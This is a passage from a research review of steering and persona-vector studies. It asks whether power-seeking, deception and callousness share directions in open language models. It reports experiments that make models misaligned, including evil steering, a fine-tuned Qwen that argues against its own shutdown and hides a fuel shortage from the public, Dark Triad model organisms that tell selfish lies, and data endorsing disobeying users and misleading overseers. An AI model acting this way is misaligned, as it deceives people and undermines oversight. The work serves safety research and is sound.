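Zeng and colleagues tried to map a much wider range of traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then measured how much the score rose at the highest steering strength, averaged over several layers. They called a trait natural if it started at 70 or above and rose by no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. They called it intractable if it started below 70 and hardly moved, or if they couldn't build a vector for it.

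The researchers could steer Qwen3-8B toward evil. They could not at first build an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write anything when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, which left no evil answers to average. They instead built the vector from the evil answers of a version that someone else had fine-tuned to put finishing a task ahead of honesty, consent and authorization. When they added this vector to the original gpt-oss-20b, its evil score reached 61.6 at the best layer and strength.

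The standard deviation of that score was 44.4, close to the largest possible for such an average, so nearly every answer must have been either very evil or not evil at all. Some of the harmless answers were refusals that began when the model wrote in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content. A model can therefore have a direction for malice that never appears in its own answers. But Zeng and colleagues did not use random vectors as controls, so some of the effect could come from disrupting the model's safety behavior.

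None of the survey's 53 traits is power-seeking or a wish for rank or admiration. The closest are "autonomous", which can include overstepping, and "opportunistic", which can include cutting corners. Both models already scored high on these without steering, as they did on trustworthiness, one of the traits related to deceit. The others are sycophancy and hallucination, which involve saying false things but not necessarily meaning to mislead. Apathy and low empathy are the closest traits to callousness.

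The researchers steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. When they combined anger and evil, both scores fell by more than 20 points from what each vector had achieved alone. The same happened with evil and sycophancy and with evil and sarcasm. The pairs whose scores fell this way had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the pairs in which both traits were expressed. This is probably because adding two full-strength vectors that point in similar directions steers the model too strongly, and the text breaks down. The drop in scores doesn't show that anger and evil are separate in the model. Testing that would require steering with evil alone and scoring the anger, and the survey has no such results.

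### When overlapping directions change behavior

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made this kind of measurement for ordinary personality traits. They built ten vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. The vector closest to the traits at issue here is "self-interested", which they describe as competitive, skeptical and focused on personal goals.

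| Pair of vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.751 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.635 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.601 |
| Inventive and nervous, inventive and careless | Small |
| Self-interested and compassionate | Strongly negative |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 |

Some of these traits clearly overlap and others hardly do. Feng and colleagues attribute the unexpected overlaps to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. If so, the stereotype that power-seekers are ruthless could produce a similar overlap between those two traits.

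Part of the overlap may also come from a shared departure from the assistant's usual manner. Without steering, the model scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but only 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. The calm and dependable vectors both point toward the assistant's normal behavior, while the nervous and careless vectors both point away from it. Power-seeking, deceit and callousness also depart from that behavior, so their vectors could overlap even if the model's training text had no characters like Richard III, who combines all three. This doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the outgoing vector overlaps with the careless one even though the unsteered model was neither especially outgoing nor especially reserved.

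Feng and colleagues found a large overlap between the nervousness and carelessness vectors, but steering toward nervousness had only a small effect on carelessness. At strength 2, it raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, while the carelessness vector raised carelessness by 81 points at strength 1. So even if the power-seeking and deception vectors had a cosine of 0.6, steering a model toward power-seeking would not necessarily make it very deceptive.

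Self-interest was the hardest trait to produce. Its score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at strength 2. At strength 1, the model complied with 25.9% of harmful requests, compared with 25.3% before steering. The inventive vector, which sounds harmless, raised compliance to 29.8%. Feng and colleagues think safety training makes self-interest harder to produce. This difficulty may be specific to this model or test, because the same end of the scale reached 4.75 out of 5 in Llama 3 8B on a different set of questions.

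A small cosine can accompany a large effect, as Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found in *Delta-Crosscoder*. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once, here a model before and after fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues added a term to its training that rewards features for explaining the difference between the two:

difference in activations ≈ (D_after − D_before)·z

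Here z is the list of feature strengths, and each D holds the features' directions in one of the models. In a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give risky financial advice, this method found a feature that could produce several kinds of misaligned behavior, even in the original model. The feature is most active on text about sexual role-play, risky investments and manipulative persuasion, and typical words in that text include "power" and "control".

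Of all the features, this one came closest to the persona vectors built with Chen and colleagues' method, but its cosine was only 0.171 with a toxic persona and 0.175 with a refusal persona. Both are above chance, since the best match among 17,920 random directions in the layer's 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. Still, a cosine of 0.171 means that the toxic persona vector accounts for just 3% of the feature's squared length. The feature is also about as close to the refusal persona, so the toxic cosine is poor evidence that it represents malice in particular.

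Kassem and colleagues suggest that their feature combines several bad behaviors that a crosscoder with more features would separate. When they trained one with about 114,000 features instead of roughly 18,000, they found around six related features for distinct harmful behaviors. Whether power-seeking and manipulation share a feature can therefore depend on how many features the crosscoder has.

### The opposite of kindness

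Evil is an extreme trait. Callousness requires only indifference, so it might be easier to produce by steering a model away from kindness. *Persona Vectors in Games* tested something close to this with its altruism vector in Qwen 2.5-7B. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered toward altruism at strength 3.

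Steering away from altruism had much less effect. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths it began to offer more money again. Prompts that encouraged self-interest also barely changed its activations. The model may be self-interested in these games by default, or selfishness may have its own direction that is not the reverse of altruism.

The language changed more clearly, becoming calculating rather than cruel. At a strength of −3, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 times without steering, and gave the lack of later consequences as a reason to keep the money. This shows disregard for the other player, but none of the malice in the stories about Alex. Very strong steering toward altruism made the model's language grandiose. A boastful tone can therefore result from steering too strongly, which makes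 it harder to measure status concern by tone.

The study also included a vector for forgiveness. In a game where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust, steering toward forgiveness led the judge to rate the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. With steering, its answers mentioned rebuilding confidence, and it sent around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, its answers expressed sympathy for the other player's difficulties and focused more on what it might gain by investing. Scoring only the explanations would have made the steering appear to work as intended.

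## The angle between a power-seeking direction and directions for honesty and harmlessness

The evil vectors could show whether making a model malicious also makes it seek control. Testing the reverse requires a direction for power-seeking. In 2026 a team working on emergent misalignment built one in each of four open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also built directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and oversight), sycophancy and confidence. They wanted a way to tell from a model's activations, using little compute, when fine-tuning was making it dangerous. They weren't testing whether power-seeking models lie, but they measured the angles between the seven directions.

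### How the team built the directions

Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, drafted system prompts for each trait. The team picked and edited ten per trait, five that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite. They paired every prompt with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side, or 300 per trait in each model. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations of the two sides, scaled to a length of 1.

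This method is close to Chen and colleagues', but without the judge that discards unsuitable answers, so all 300 activations counted whether or not the prompt had brought out the trait. A simple classifier trained on them could tell the two sides apart with at least 99.6% accuracy for most combinations of model, layer and trait. However, the team point out that the classifier was recognizing the system prompt rather than the trait. A difference of averages can also reflect the system prompt.

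The angle depends a good deal on how the prompts are worded. One positive prompt for power-seeking tells the model to "subtly steer conversations", and a negative one describes full deference to human oversight. Steering a conversation without the other person noticing is a mild form of manipulation, so the team probably built some dishonesty into the power-seeking direction. They probably also built in a lack of corrigibility, since deferring to oversight is more or less what corrigibility means. The pair of honest officials, by contrast, differ only in how much authority they want.

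Harmlessness is only a proxy for the absence of callousness. In a chat model, being harmless largely means declining to help with dangerous things. A model can refuse to explain how to make a poison without caring about anybody, and it can sympathize with a patient while giving terrible medical advice. None of the seven traits is concern for status. Confidence is the closest, but a model can answer a question about train times confidently without seeking admiration.

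### The cosines

The team sorted the traits into a favorable group (honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility) and an unfavorable one (sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence). The cosines were positive on average within each group in every model, and negative between the groups.

| Model | Layer | Mean cosine between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | −0.34 |
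| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | −0.45 |

Chance is very unlikely to produce these values. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, in which the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so even −0.20 is about 12 standard deviations from zero. A stricter test would compare these values with the cosines between the power-seeking direction and directions for neutral qualities such as formality or humor. The team also built those directions, but for a different purpose.

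Each figure averages 12 pairs (four favorable traits, each paired with three unfavorable ones), and power-seeking and honesty are only one of those pairs. In Llama, that pair could have a cosine of exactly zero and the average would still be −0.38 if the other 11 averaged −0.41. Other pairs, such as sycophancy and honesty or confidence and corrigibility, could account for most of the negative average. The averages make it likely that the power-seeking direction points somewhat away from honesty and harmlessness, but they don't give the angle for either pair.

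If the villain stereotype is the explanation, it is also a little odd that the unfavorable group includes sycophancy, since a tyrant doesn't tell people what they want to hear. If the sycophancy and power-seeking directions still point partly the same way, they most likely share a departure from the assistant's normal behavior, as with Feng and colleagues' nervousness and carelessness vectors.

### What a push does by arithmetic alone

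Suppose, for illustration, that the cosine between power-seeking and honesty in Llama really is −0.38. A researcher reads honesty by taking the product of the activations h with the honesty direction u, and pushes the model toward power-seeking by adding a multiple a of the power-seeking direction v. Both directions have a length of 1. The honesty reading then changes by

(h + a·v)·u − h·u = a·(v·u) = a × cosine

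so a push of 10 units toward power lowers the reading by 3.8. The rest of the push, about 9.25 units of it, is perpendicular to honesty and leaves the reading alone.

The fall in the honesty reading follows from the cosine alone, before the model has processed the changed activations, so reporting it as a separate finding would count the same fact twice. It is also symmetrical, because a push of 10 units toward honesty would lower the power-seeking reading by 3.8 too. A learned association from wanting power to lying needn't be symmetrical, because many people who lie don't want power.

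Only a change beyond this amount can be evidence about the model's own processing, and it has to be measured in later layers or in behavior. The honesty direction in a later layer may differ from the one at the layer where the push was added, so the expected change has to be calculated from the later direction. If the push has a cosine of −0.30 with that direction, a push of 10 units should cause a fall of 3. If the measured fall is 8, the layers in between produced the other 5 units, though these would still need to be compared with the effect of random vectors.

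The team steered the models along the power-seeking direction and the other six only to choose which layer to use. They asked each model what it thought of the idea that the earth is flat, whether to put all one's savings in a single stock, and whether it is ever okay to lie. They added each direction at a strength of 16, then subtracted it, and measured how many characters of the answer changed. A direction passes this test if it changes the text a lot in any way. In their example for sycophancy, at a strength of 8, Llama answered the question about lying by repeatedly calling the user a genius, so at least that direction does roughly what its name suggests. They did not score the honesty of the answers produced with the power-seeking direction, the measurement that would matter most here.

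### The main axis of fine-tuning drift

Most of the study concerns what happens to the seven readings during fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned each model on four sets of examples: insecure code, bad medical advice, compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary grade-school math. Each combination ran three times, for 48 runs in all. At checkpoints during training they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations and computed the drift in each trait:

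drift in trait t = (reading during fine-tuning − reading before) / length of the original activations

Each run thus produces a list of seven drift values. Principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, showed that a single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation among these lists. A run's position on the axis is a weighted sum of its seven drift values, with weights that include +0.60 for harmlessness, +0.30 for honesty and −0.31 for power-seeking. Harmful fine-tuning moved models toward the negative end, which corresponds to less harmlessness, less honesty and more power-seeking.

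Although this pattern matches the stereotype, power-seeking makes up only about a tenth of the axis, since the squares of the seven weights sum to 1 and 0.31² is 0.096. An earlier version of the analysis gave power-seeking a weight of −0.42 on an axis that accounted for 65.5% of the variation, so the exact figures depend on analytical choices. Also, nobody directly manipulated power-seeking in these runs. Training on bad medical advice could lower honesty and raise power-seeking without one causing the other.

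The overlap among the directions also produces some of the axis by itself. Suppose that all 21 pairs of traits had cosines of the same size c, with signs that matched the two groups. Then even drifts in completely random directions would yield a main axis with a share of the variance equal to

(1 + 6c) / 7

which comes to 31% for Qwen's 0.20, 47% for Llama's 0.38 and 53% for Gemma's 0.45. This is a rough calculation, because the real cosines vary from pair to pair. It suggests that the overlap can explain a good part of the 78.6% but not all of it. The 48 runs also contain only 16 distinct combinations of model and training data, and with so few, one or two large drifts can dominate the result.

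The proper control is whitening, which re-expresses the readings so that overlap between the directions no longer makes them move together. For just two traits, one can keep the power-seeking reading as it is and replace the honesty reading with

(drift in honesty − c × drift in power-seeking) / √(1 − c²)

With c = −0.38, the pure push from the last section changes the corrected honesty reading by −3.8 + 3.8 = 0. This is the right result, because the push changed the original reading only through the angle between the two directions. Whitening makes the equivalent correction for all seven directions at once. If harmful fine-tuning still moves the corrected readings along one axis, the traits are changing together for a reason other than the angles between their directions. The villain is one possible reason, but there are others, such as the training data.

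### Why the axis is not an axis of malice

Training on harmless data can move a model along the same axis. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on grade-school math moved the models in almost exactly the same direction as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, with cosines to the main axis of 0.90 or more, but not as far. In Mistral and Qwen, the drift from math was both shorter and less well aligned with the axis. Math problems are unlikely to teach a model harmful traits, so some of the drift more plausibly reflects a general weakening of habits learned in chat training, which almost any further training can cause.

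Distance along the main axis is also not enough to predict how often a model gives misaligned answers. The team compared two Llama runs that had reached nearly the same position on it. The run trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, and the run trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. The two runs' lists of seven readings differed, so the lists captured a difference between the runs that the main axis did not.

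A closer comparison used stories about extreme sports. The harmful version of each story endorsed reckless behavior, and GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious version for the same prompt. The team trained separate copies of each model on the two versions. After training on the reckless stories, the models gave misaligned answers between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than half a percent after training on the careful ones. Yet the careful stories moved Llama's seven readings 72% as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen's 65% as far. A rise in a power-seeking or dishonesty reading during fine-tuning therefore needs to be compared with the change in a matched harmless run.

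Fine-tuning seems to change a model's position along its trait directions more than it changes how those directions are arranged. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped the directions for a model's personality traits, including the Dark Triad and evil, and found that their arrangement stays highly stable when fine-tuning makes the model misaligned. This is some support for reading a fine-tuned model with directions taken from the original, as the team did. The stability doesn't show where the arrangement came from, because an overlap between power-seeking and dishonesty would survive fine-tuning whether it originated in a novelist's clichés or a badly worded system prompt.

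### How much the power-seeking direction can be trusted

The team ran two checks on whether their directions depended on the particular prompts. First, they rebuilt each direction from random selections of three positive and three negative prompts. The new versions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals, and the lowest value was 0.68, for corrigibility in Qwen. Second, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite all 70 prompts while preserving their meaning and intensity. The average fell to 0.88, and the lowest value was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen. These two low values may be related, since the prompts for power-seeking and corrigibility are partly each other's opposites.

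A cosine of 0.65, or an angle of about 49 degrees, is low for two directions that have the same name and were produced by the same method. If the first has a cosine of −0.20 with honesty, the second could have any cosine with honesty from −0.87 to +0.61. The most likely value is near 0.65 × −0.20 = −0.13 if whatever the rewording changed is unrelated to honesty. But the rewording may well have changed how manipulative the power-seeker sounded, and in that case the angle to honesty would be especially likely to change.

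Power-seeking also contributed least to detecting misalignment. The team trained a statistical model to predict from the seven readings how often a fine-tuned model would misbehave. On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, it missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms. It missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when the team replaced the alignment traits with seven neutral qualities, and 43.9% with seven random directions, so the alignment directions carry relevant information as a set. But when the team removed traits one at a time, it dropped power-seeking first, and honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same decisions as all seven. The power-seeking reading had moved very little in most of the runs.

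The models may still have become more power-seeking, because the reading turned out to be a poor guide to that. The team also tested the models' behavior, with 20 prompts for each trait, and compared changes in behavior with changes in the readings across 593 checkpoints. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, giving higher scores to safer ones, meaning those that were more honest, more harmless or less power-seeking. The table gives the rank correlations.

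| Reading that rose | Honest behavior | Harmless behavior | Behavior free of power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Harmlessness | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| Power-seeking | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.04 |

Models whose activations had drifted toward power-seeking were no more power-seeking in what they wrote, and they were slightly more honest and less harmful. If they had been more power-seeking, the last row would have a clearly negative number on the right, and if they had also been more deceptive and harmful, the whole row would be negative.

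I would not build a case against the stereotype on this row, tempting as it is.

The checkpoints pool four models and four kinds of training data, and checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so a difference between, say, Mistral and Gemma could produce such correlations. On average, a reading also correlated no more strongly with the behavior it was meant to measure than with the other six (0.27 in both cases). After the team removed the influence of the main axis, a reading correlated less strongly with its own behavior (0.20) than with the others (0.28). The team recommends treating the seven directions as a joint set of coordinates, not as separate gauges of honesty, power-seeking and so on. A cosine between two of them is therefore hard to interpret as a relation between two traits.

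### Reading a trait and pushing it

The team used the difference of averages both to read a trait and to steer toward it, but a direction can be good at one of these and poor at the other. One sign of this is the small overlap between the team's seven trait directions and the directions that Soligo and colleagues had published for making the larger Qwen2.5 14B misaligned. On average, only 0.34% of the published directions' squared length lay in the space spanned by the team's seven, which is within the range for random directions. A direction with that little overlap has a cosine of at most about 0.06 with any of the seven. The angles alone would suggest that the published directions had nothing to do with honesty or harmlessness, even though they make the model misaligned.

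Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the difference systematically in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their main concepts were truthfulness and the sentiment of reviews. They started from the fact that a difference of averages ignores how widely the examples on each side are spread. If one of the numbers in the activations differs between true and false answers but also jumps around a great deal among the true ones, it is a bad number to rely on for detection. A probe, meaning a direction meant for reading, should give it less weight. Sadeghi and Becker wrote down a whole family of directions:

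w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of averages, Σ describes the spread within each side, I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable constant. When λ is very large, w points in nearly the same direction as Δμ. As λ shrinks, w accounts more for the spread.

They tried 13 settings of the dial, plus the difference of averages itself, and measured how well each direction worked for detection and for steering. They scored detection by how often a randomly chosen true answer got a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, and likewise for positive and negative reviews. The best directions ranked the pair correctly 96% to 98% of the time, and the difference of averages only 60% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For steering, the difference of averages did better than the best detectors, and the most effective directions lay much closer to it. The best detector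 of truthfulness changed the models' preference for true answers by only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 cases.

Sadeghi and Becker made these comparisons at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. This is stricter than adding vectors of equal length, because some directions disturb a model more than others. The gap in steering between the best detector and the difference of averages still depends on the concept. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well when the texts used for reading and steering differed. When the texts were the same, the detector usually steered less well.

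They also tested whether projection predicts behavior. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ has any effect. Then the effect of another direction, relative to that of Δμ, should equal its cosine with Δμ multiplied by how many times harder one can push along it than along Δμ for the same side effect. The table compares this prediction with the measured effect for a direction near the best detector.

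| Model | Truthfulness, predicted | Truthfulness, measured | Sentiment, predicted | Sentiment, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Across the whole family of directions, the prediction matched the shape of the curve, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. But individual values could be off by nearly a factor of two in either direction, even though the two directions represented the same concept. Power-seeking and honesty are different concepts, so predicting an amount of lying from the cosine of −0.38 between them would be much more speculative. Sadeghi and Becker also measure truthfulness by whether a model prefers the true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. A perfectly sincere model can get those questions wrong, so a low score doesn't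 show that a model is lying.

The angle between power-seeking and deception depends on which deception direction is used. For example, in a layer with two numbers, deceptive answers might exceed honest ones by (2, 1) on average. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 8 and the second has a variance of 1. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the best detector, (0.25, 1), which is the same direction as (1, 4). If the power-seeking direction is (4, −1), its cosine with the difference of averages is 7/(√17 × √5), or 0.76, so steering along it seems to increase deception steeply. But its dot product with (1, 4) is 4 − 4 = 0, so the cosine is also zero and the detector registers no change. The cosines in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma all come from differences of averages, and a better detector of dishonesty could have a very different angle to power-seeking in these models.

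## A power-seeking vector taken from a fine-tuned Qwen model

The team that measured the seven directions steered its models toward power-seeking but never scored the resulting text for dishonesty or malice. An independent researcher came closer to doing this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built mainly for programming, to find out whether power-seeking is separate from emergent misalignment.

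### Training on office intrigue

The experiment began with 6,000 prompts and answers in which a Machiavellian character deals with situations at work. The researcher had a language model remove examples that openly suggested malicious intent, then fine-tuned only layers 41 and 53 of a 64-layer Qwen model. Chen and colleagues had found that persona vectors worked best at layer 20 of 28 in a smaller Qwen model. The same relative depth in the larger model is about layer 46, so the researcher picked a layer on either side of it.

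The test prompts covered five domains: organizational planning, running an online gaming guild, oversight and shutdown, competition, and scarce resources. Each domain had 50 to 100 prompts. A judge model gave each answer two scores from 1 to 100, one for overt misalignment (openly malicious or unsafe intent) and one for covert power-seeking (strategies for consolidating influence that need not be malicious, unethical or illegal). Both scores were low before fine-tuning. The table gives the averages afterward. The last row can be calculated from the other two rows if every domain counts equally.

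| Domains | Power-seeking | Overt misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| The four without scarce resources | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| Scarce resources alone | About 46 | About 53 |

Some of the fine-tuned model's answers were mild and required no lying. To make money quickly, it suggested freelance work and becoming indispensable in some niche. To persuade its overseers not to shut it down, it proposed auditing itself, publishing the findings and winning allies. But for a fuel shortage, it recommended supplying essential services first and hiding the wider shortage so that people would keep trusting their leaders.

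The answer about money is also advice to someone else. A model that tells a user how to get ahead isn't necessarily seeking power for itself, and the power-seeking score doesn't distinguish between the two.

### The vector and its two voices

To build the vector, the researcher had the original and fine-tuned models answer the organizational planning prompts. Each model then read its own answers again, and the researcher averaged the activations over the answer tokens at layers 41 and 53 and subtracted:

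v_power = μ_tuned − μ_base

In the usual persona-vector recipe, one model answers under two different system prompts. Here two different networks read two different sets of answers, so the vector has two parts:

v_power = [μ_tuned(Y_tuned) − μ_base(Y_tuned)] + [μ_base(Y_tuned) − μ_base(Y_base)]

Y_tuned and Y_base are the answers that the fine-tuned and original models wrote. The first bracket is how training changed the network, measured on the same text. The second is the difference between the texts, including their subject, tone, layout and length. Every layer before layer 41 is the same in both models, so the second bracket could easily be larger than the first at that layer. Running the original model on the fine-tuned model's answers would separate the two.

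The researcher added the vectors to the original model at strengths of 1, 3 and 5. At 1, almost nothing changed, and the model listed education, health care, climate action and a fairer economy when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. At 3 and 5, the power-seeking scores rose sharply in several domains.

At 5, many answers mixed benign and power-seeking passages. Asked the same question about ruling the world, the model described a society flourishing under a wise leader and added that true power belongs to the people. A few sentences later, the leader was using propaganda to hold on to power, silencing critics and only pretending to be kind. Other answers reversed the order. In one about changing history, the model first told the user that their decisions now served its own vision of control, then offered a "refined" answer about preventing the transatlantic slave trade.

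The researcher's main explanation is that steering starts a manipulative pattern, which the model's alignment training later overrides. The researcher also suggests that random word sampling may lead the model into manipulative text before it returns to more probable, harmless text. The dataset could be a third cause, because an answer about scuba diving includes a statement that it will be revised to fit the instruction better, which reads like a remark left over from preparing training examples. If some examples contained such remarks, the vector could encode a tendency to produce them. Searching the 6,000 examples would quickly show whether they did.

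The two voices may come from steering too hard, and they may not be typical of the fine-tuned model. At a strength of 5, the push is five times the average difference between the two models. It is even larger at layer 53, because the push at layer 41 carries forward and the layer 53 vector already includes some of the same shift. At a strength of 1, the push equals the average difference, but it hardly changed the answers, while fine-tuning changed them a great deal. The average difference therefore misses most of what the training did.

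The researcher argues that this isn't ordinary breakdown, because the manipulative passages are coherent and use the same strategies on many prompts. That is a fair point, but the experiment had no random-vector control. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran one in a related model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they added a misalignment direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of equal length. The misalignment direction had a real effect, but a random vector could produce a good part of it.

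### Whether two scores show two traits

The researcher concludes that power-seeking and misalignment are distinct traits. The main evidence, an eight-point gap between the two averages, is weak because both scores rose a long way. If both had started at 10, for example, power-seeking would have risen by 44 points and misalignment by 36, or 82% as much. Two traits that move together could produce the same result.

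Averages also can't show whether the two traits appear in the same answers. Suppose one answer scores 34 for power-seeking and 26 for misalignment, and another scores 74 and 66. The averages are 54 and 46, and the answer that scores higher for power-seeking also scores higher for misalignment. If the two misalignment scores were swapped, the averages would stay the same, but the answer that scores higher for power-seeking would score lower for misalignment. The scores for individual answers would distinguish these cases.

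The judge's scores could overstate or understate the link between power-seeking and misalignment. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays and found that sub-scores from a single request reflected a shared impression of the essay. Asking for each score separately halved this effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it scores at the same time. A shared impression could make misalignment seem to rise when only power-seeking had changed. But a judge can also be stricter about one trait than the other, which would make traits that had risen equally seem to differ. The level of a score also depends heavily on the judge. Two of Sunkavalli's judges differed by an average of 219 points on a scale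 of 0 to 1,000, though they agreed about equally well with human graders.

The scarce-resources domain gives the separation claim some support. Power-seeking scores were about 10 points lower there than in the other domains, and misalignment scores were about 8 points higher, so the judge wasn't just giving both traits the same score. The prompts may explain the difference, though, because rationing fuel gives a model many chances to be unfair and few to increase its own influence.

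The experiment's design probably produced some of the separation between the two scores. The researcher removed openly malicious examples from the training data, which would favor a model that seeks power without open malice. The power-seeking score also covers covert behavior, while the misalignment score covers overt behavior, so quiet manipulation can count as power-seeking without counting as misalignment. If steering made the model more deceptive, the power-seeking score could rise while the misalignment score stayed the same, and the result would look like a lack of co-activation even though deception had increased. Testing for that requires separate scores for deceit and callousness, which the experiment didn't have.

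### Where the manipulation may come from

A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of a schemer will probably write like one, so the vector may carry that style along with any tendency to seek power. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and found that the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models contains a good deal of the training material. They measured this difference on the first few tokens of random web text, then added it to the fine-tuned model's activations. With the difference added, a copy of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about high-growth stocks.

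In the power-seeking experiment, the activations came from the models' own answers about organizations, so the subject and style of those answers could enter the vector even more easily. Minder and colleagues removed much of the bias by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one unrelated example for every ten training examples helped considerably, though in one model it also weakened what the training was meant to teach.

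No one seems to have directly repeated the Qwen experiment. The nearest comparison is *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, in which Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured lying and callousness separately. They fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on extreme answers to personality questionnaires. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items. In the lying test, the model could send another player a false message that raised its own payoff and lowered the other player's. The models answered with numbers or binary choices, so the results didn't depend on a judge's impression of their tone.

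| Measure | Original models | After Machiavellian training |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Approval of harm without a moral justification | 22.3% | 54.0% |
| Empathy scale on which low scores mean pleasure in others' pain (1–5) | 4.64 | 2.39 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 |

Machiavellian training moved every score in the direction of the stereotype, but it had a larger effect on callousness than on lying. Lying rose by about 0.6 standard deviations, while approval of harm rose by 1.6 and the empathy score fell by 2.3. The models trained on narcissism lied slightly more, on average 1.62 times out of 3.

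Lulla and colleagues point out that none of their examples explicitly instructs a model to deceive or harm anyone. But the Machiavellian questionnaires include items about cheating and manipulation, and the training answers endorse both. The result therefore shows that a few statements of that kind can change a model's behavior broadly, but not what a wish for control would do by itself. The fine-tuned models also followed ordinary instructions poorly, because they had overfitted to the short answers in their training.

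*Spillover model organism*, by cds-jb, uses training data much further from Machiavelli. It trained Qwen3-14B on 48 synthetic documents about an AI finishing its current task, then tested whether the model also endorsed more serious behavior. The behaviors range from finishing a task after the user says to stop, through acquiring computing power without permission, to misleading overseers and reducing human control. Across 944 test statements, the average probability of the power-seeking answer was 0.36. It was 0.28 for topics close to the training material and 0.31 for distant ones, so it did not fall as topics grew more distant, as expected. These averages don't separate deception from the other behaviors, and without the original model's scores we can't tell how much the training changed the model. The dataset isn't limited to harmless ambition either, since even the mildest behavior in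 it involves disobeying a user.

### Training on honest ambition

Psychologists distinguish wanting control from manipulating people to get it. One of the questionnaires that Lulla and colleagues used, the Machiavellian Personality Scale, has 16 items in four groups. *Entrepreneurial Intentions of Teams* describes five items on amoral manipulation, three on desire for status, three on desire for control, and five on distrust of others. For example, one manipulation item is about cheating when there is little chance of being caught, and one control item is about enjoying control over others. *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* found the same four groups among Italian respondents. The groups aren't perfectly separate, since one of the status items is about wanting to be rich and powerful.

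A cheap first test would repeat the questionnaire training with only the control items, then with only the manipulation items. Three items are very few, however, and enjoying control over others already sounds a little sinister. A better dataset would describe open and lawful ambition, such as a manager who applies for a larger role, explains why she wants it and accepts the decision if she loses. The earlier comparison of honest and dishonest officials could then become four training sets about the same workplace situations, each for a separate copy of the model:

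| Character's goal | Honest answers | Manipulative answers |
|---|---|---|
| More control | Applies for the larger role and states her reasons | Spreads false doubts about her rival |
| No more control than she has | Recommends a well-qualified colleague | Invents an illness to get a day off |

The honest-ambition vector would come from the two honest copies:

v_ambition = μ(more control, honest) − μ(no more control, honest)

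The researcher would record every copy's activations on the same neutral text, so differences between answers, which affected the original vector, would not affect this one. The shared workplace setting would also largely cancel out. Subtracting the activations of the two manipulative copies in the same way would give a second ambition vector, and subtracting those of the two copies that don't want more control would give a vector for manipulation alone.

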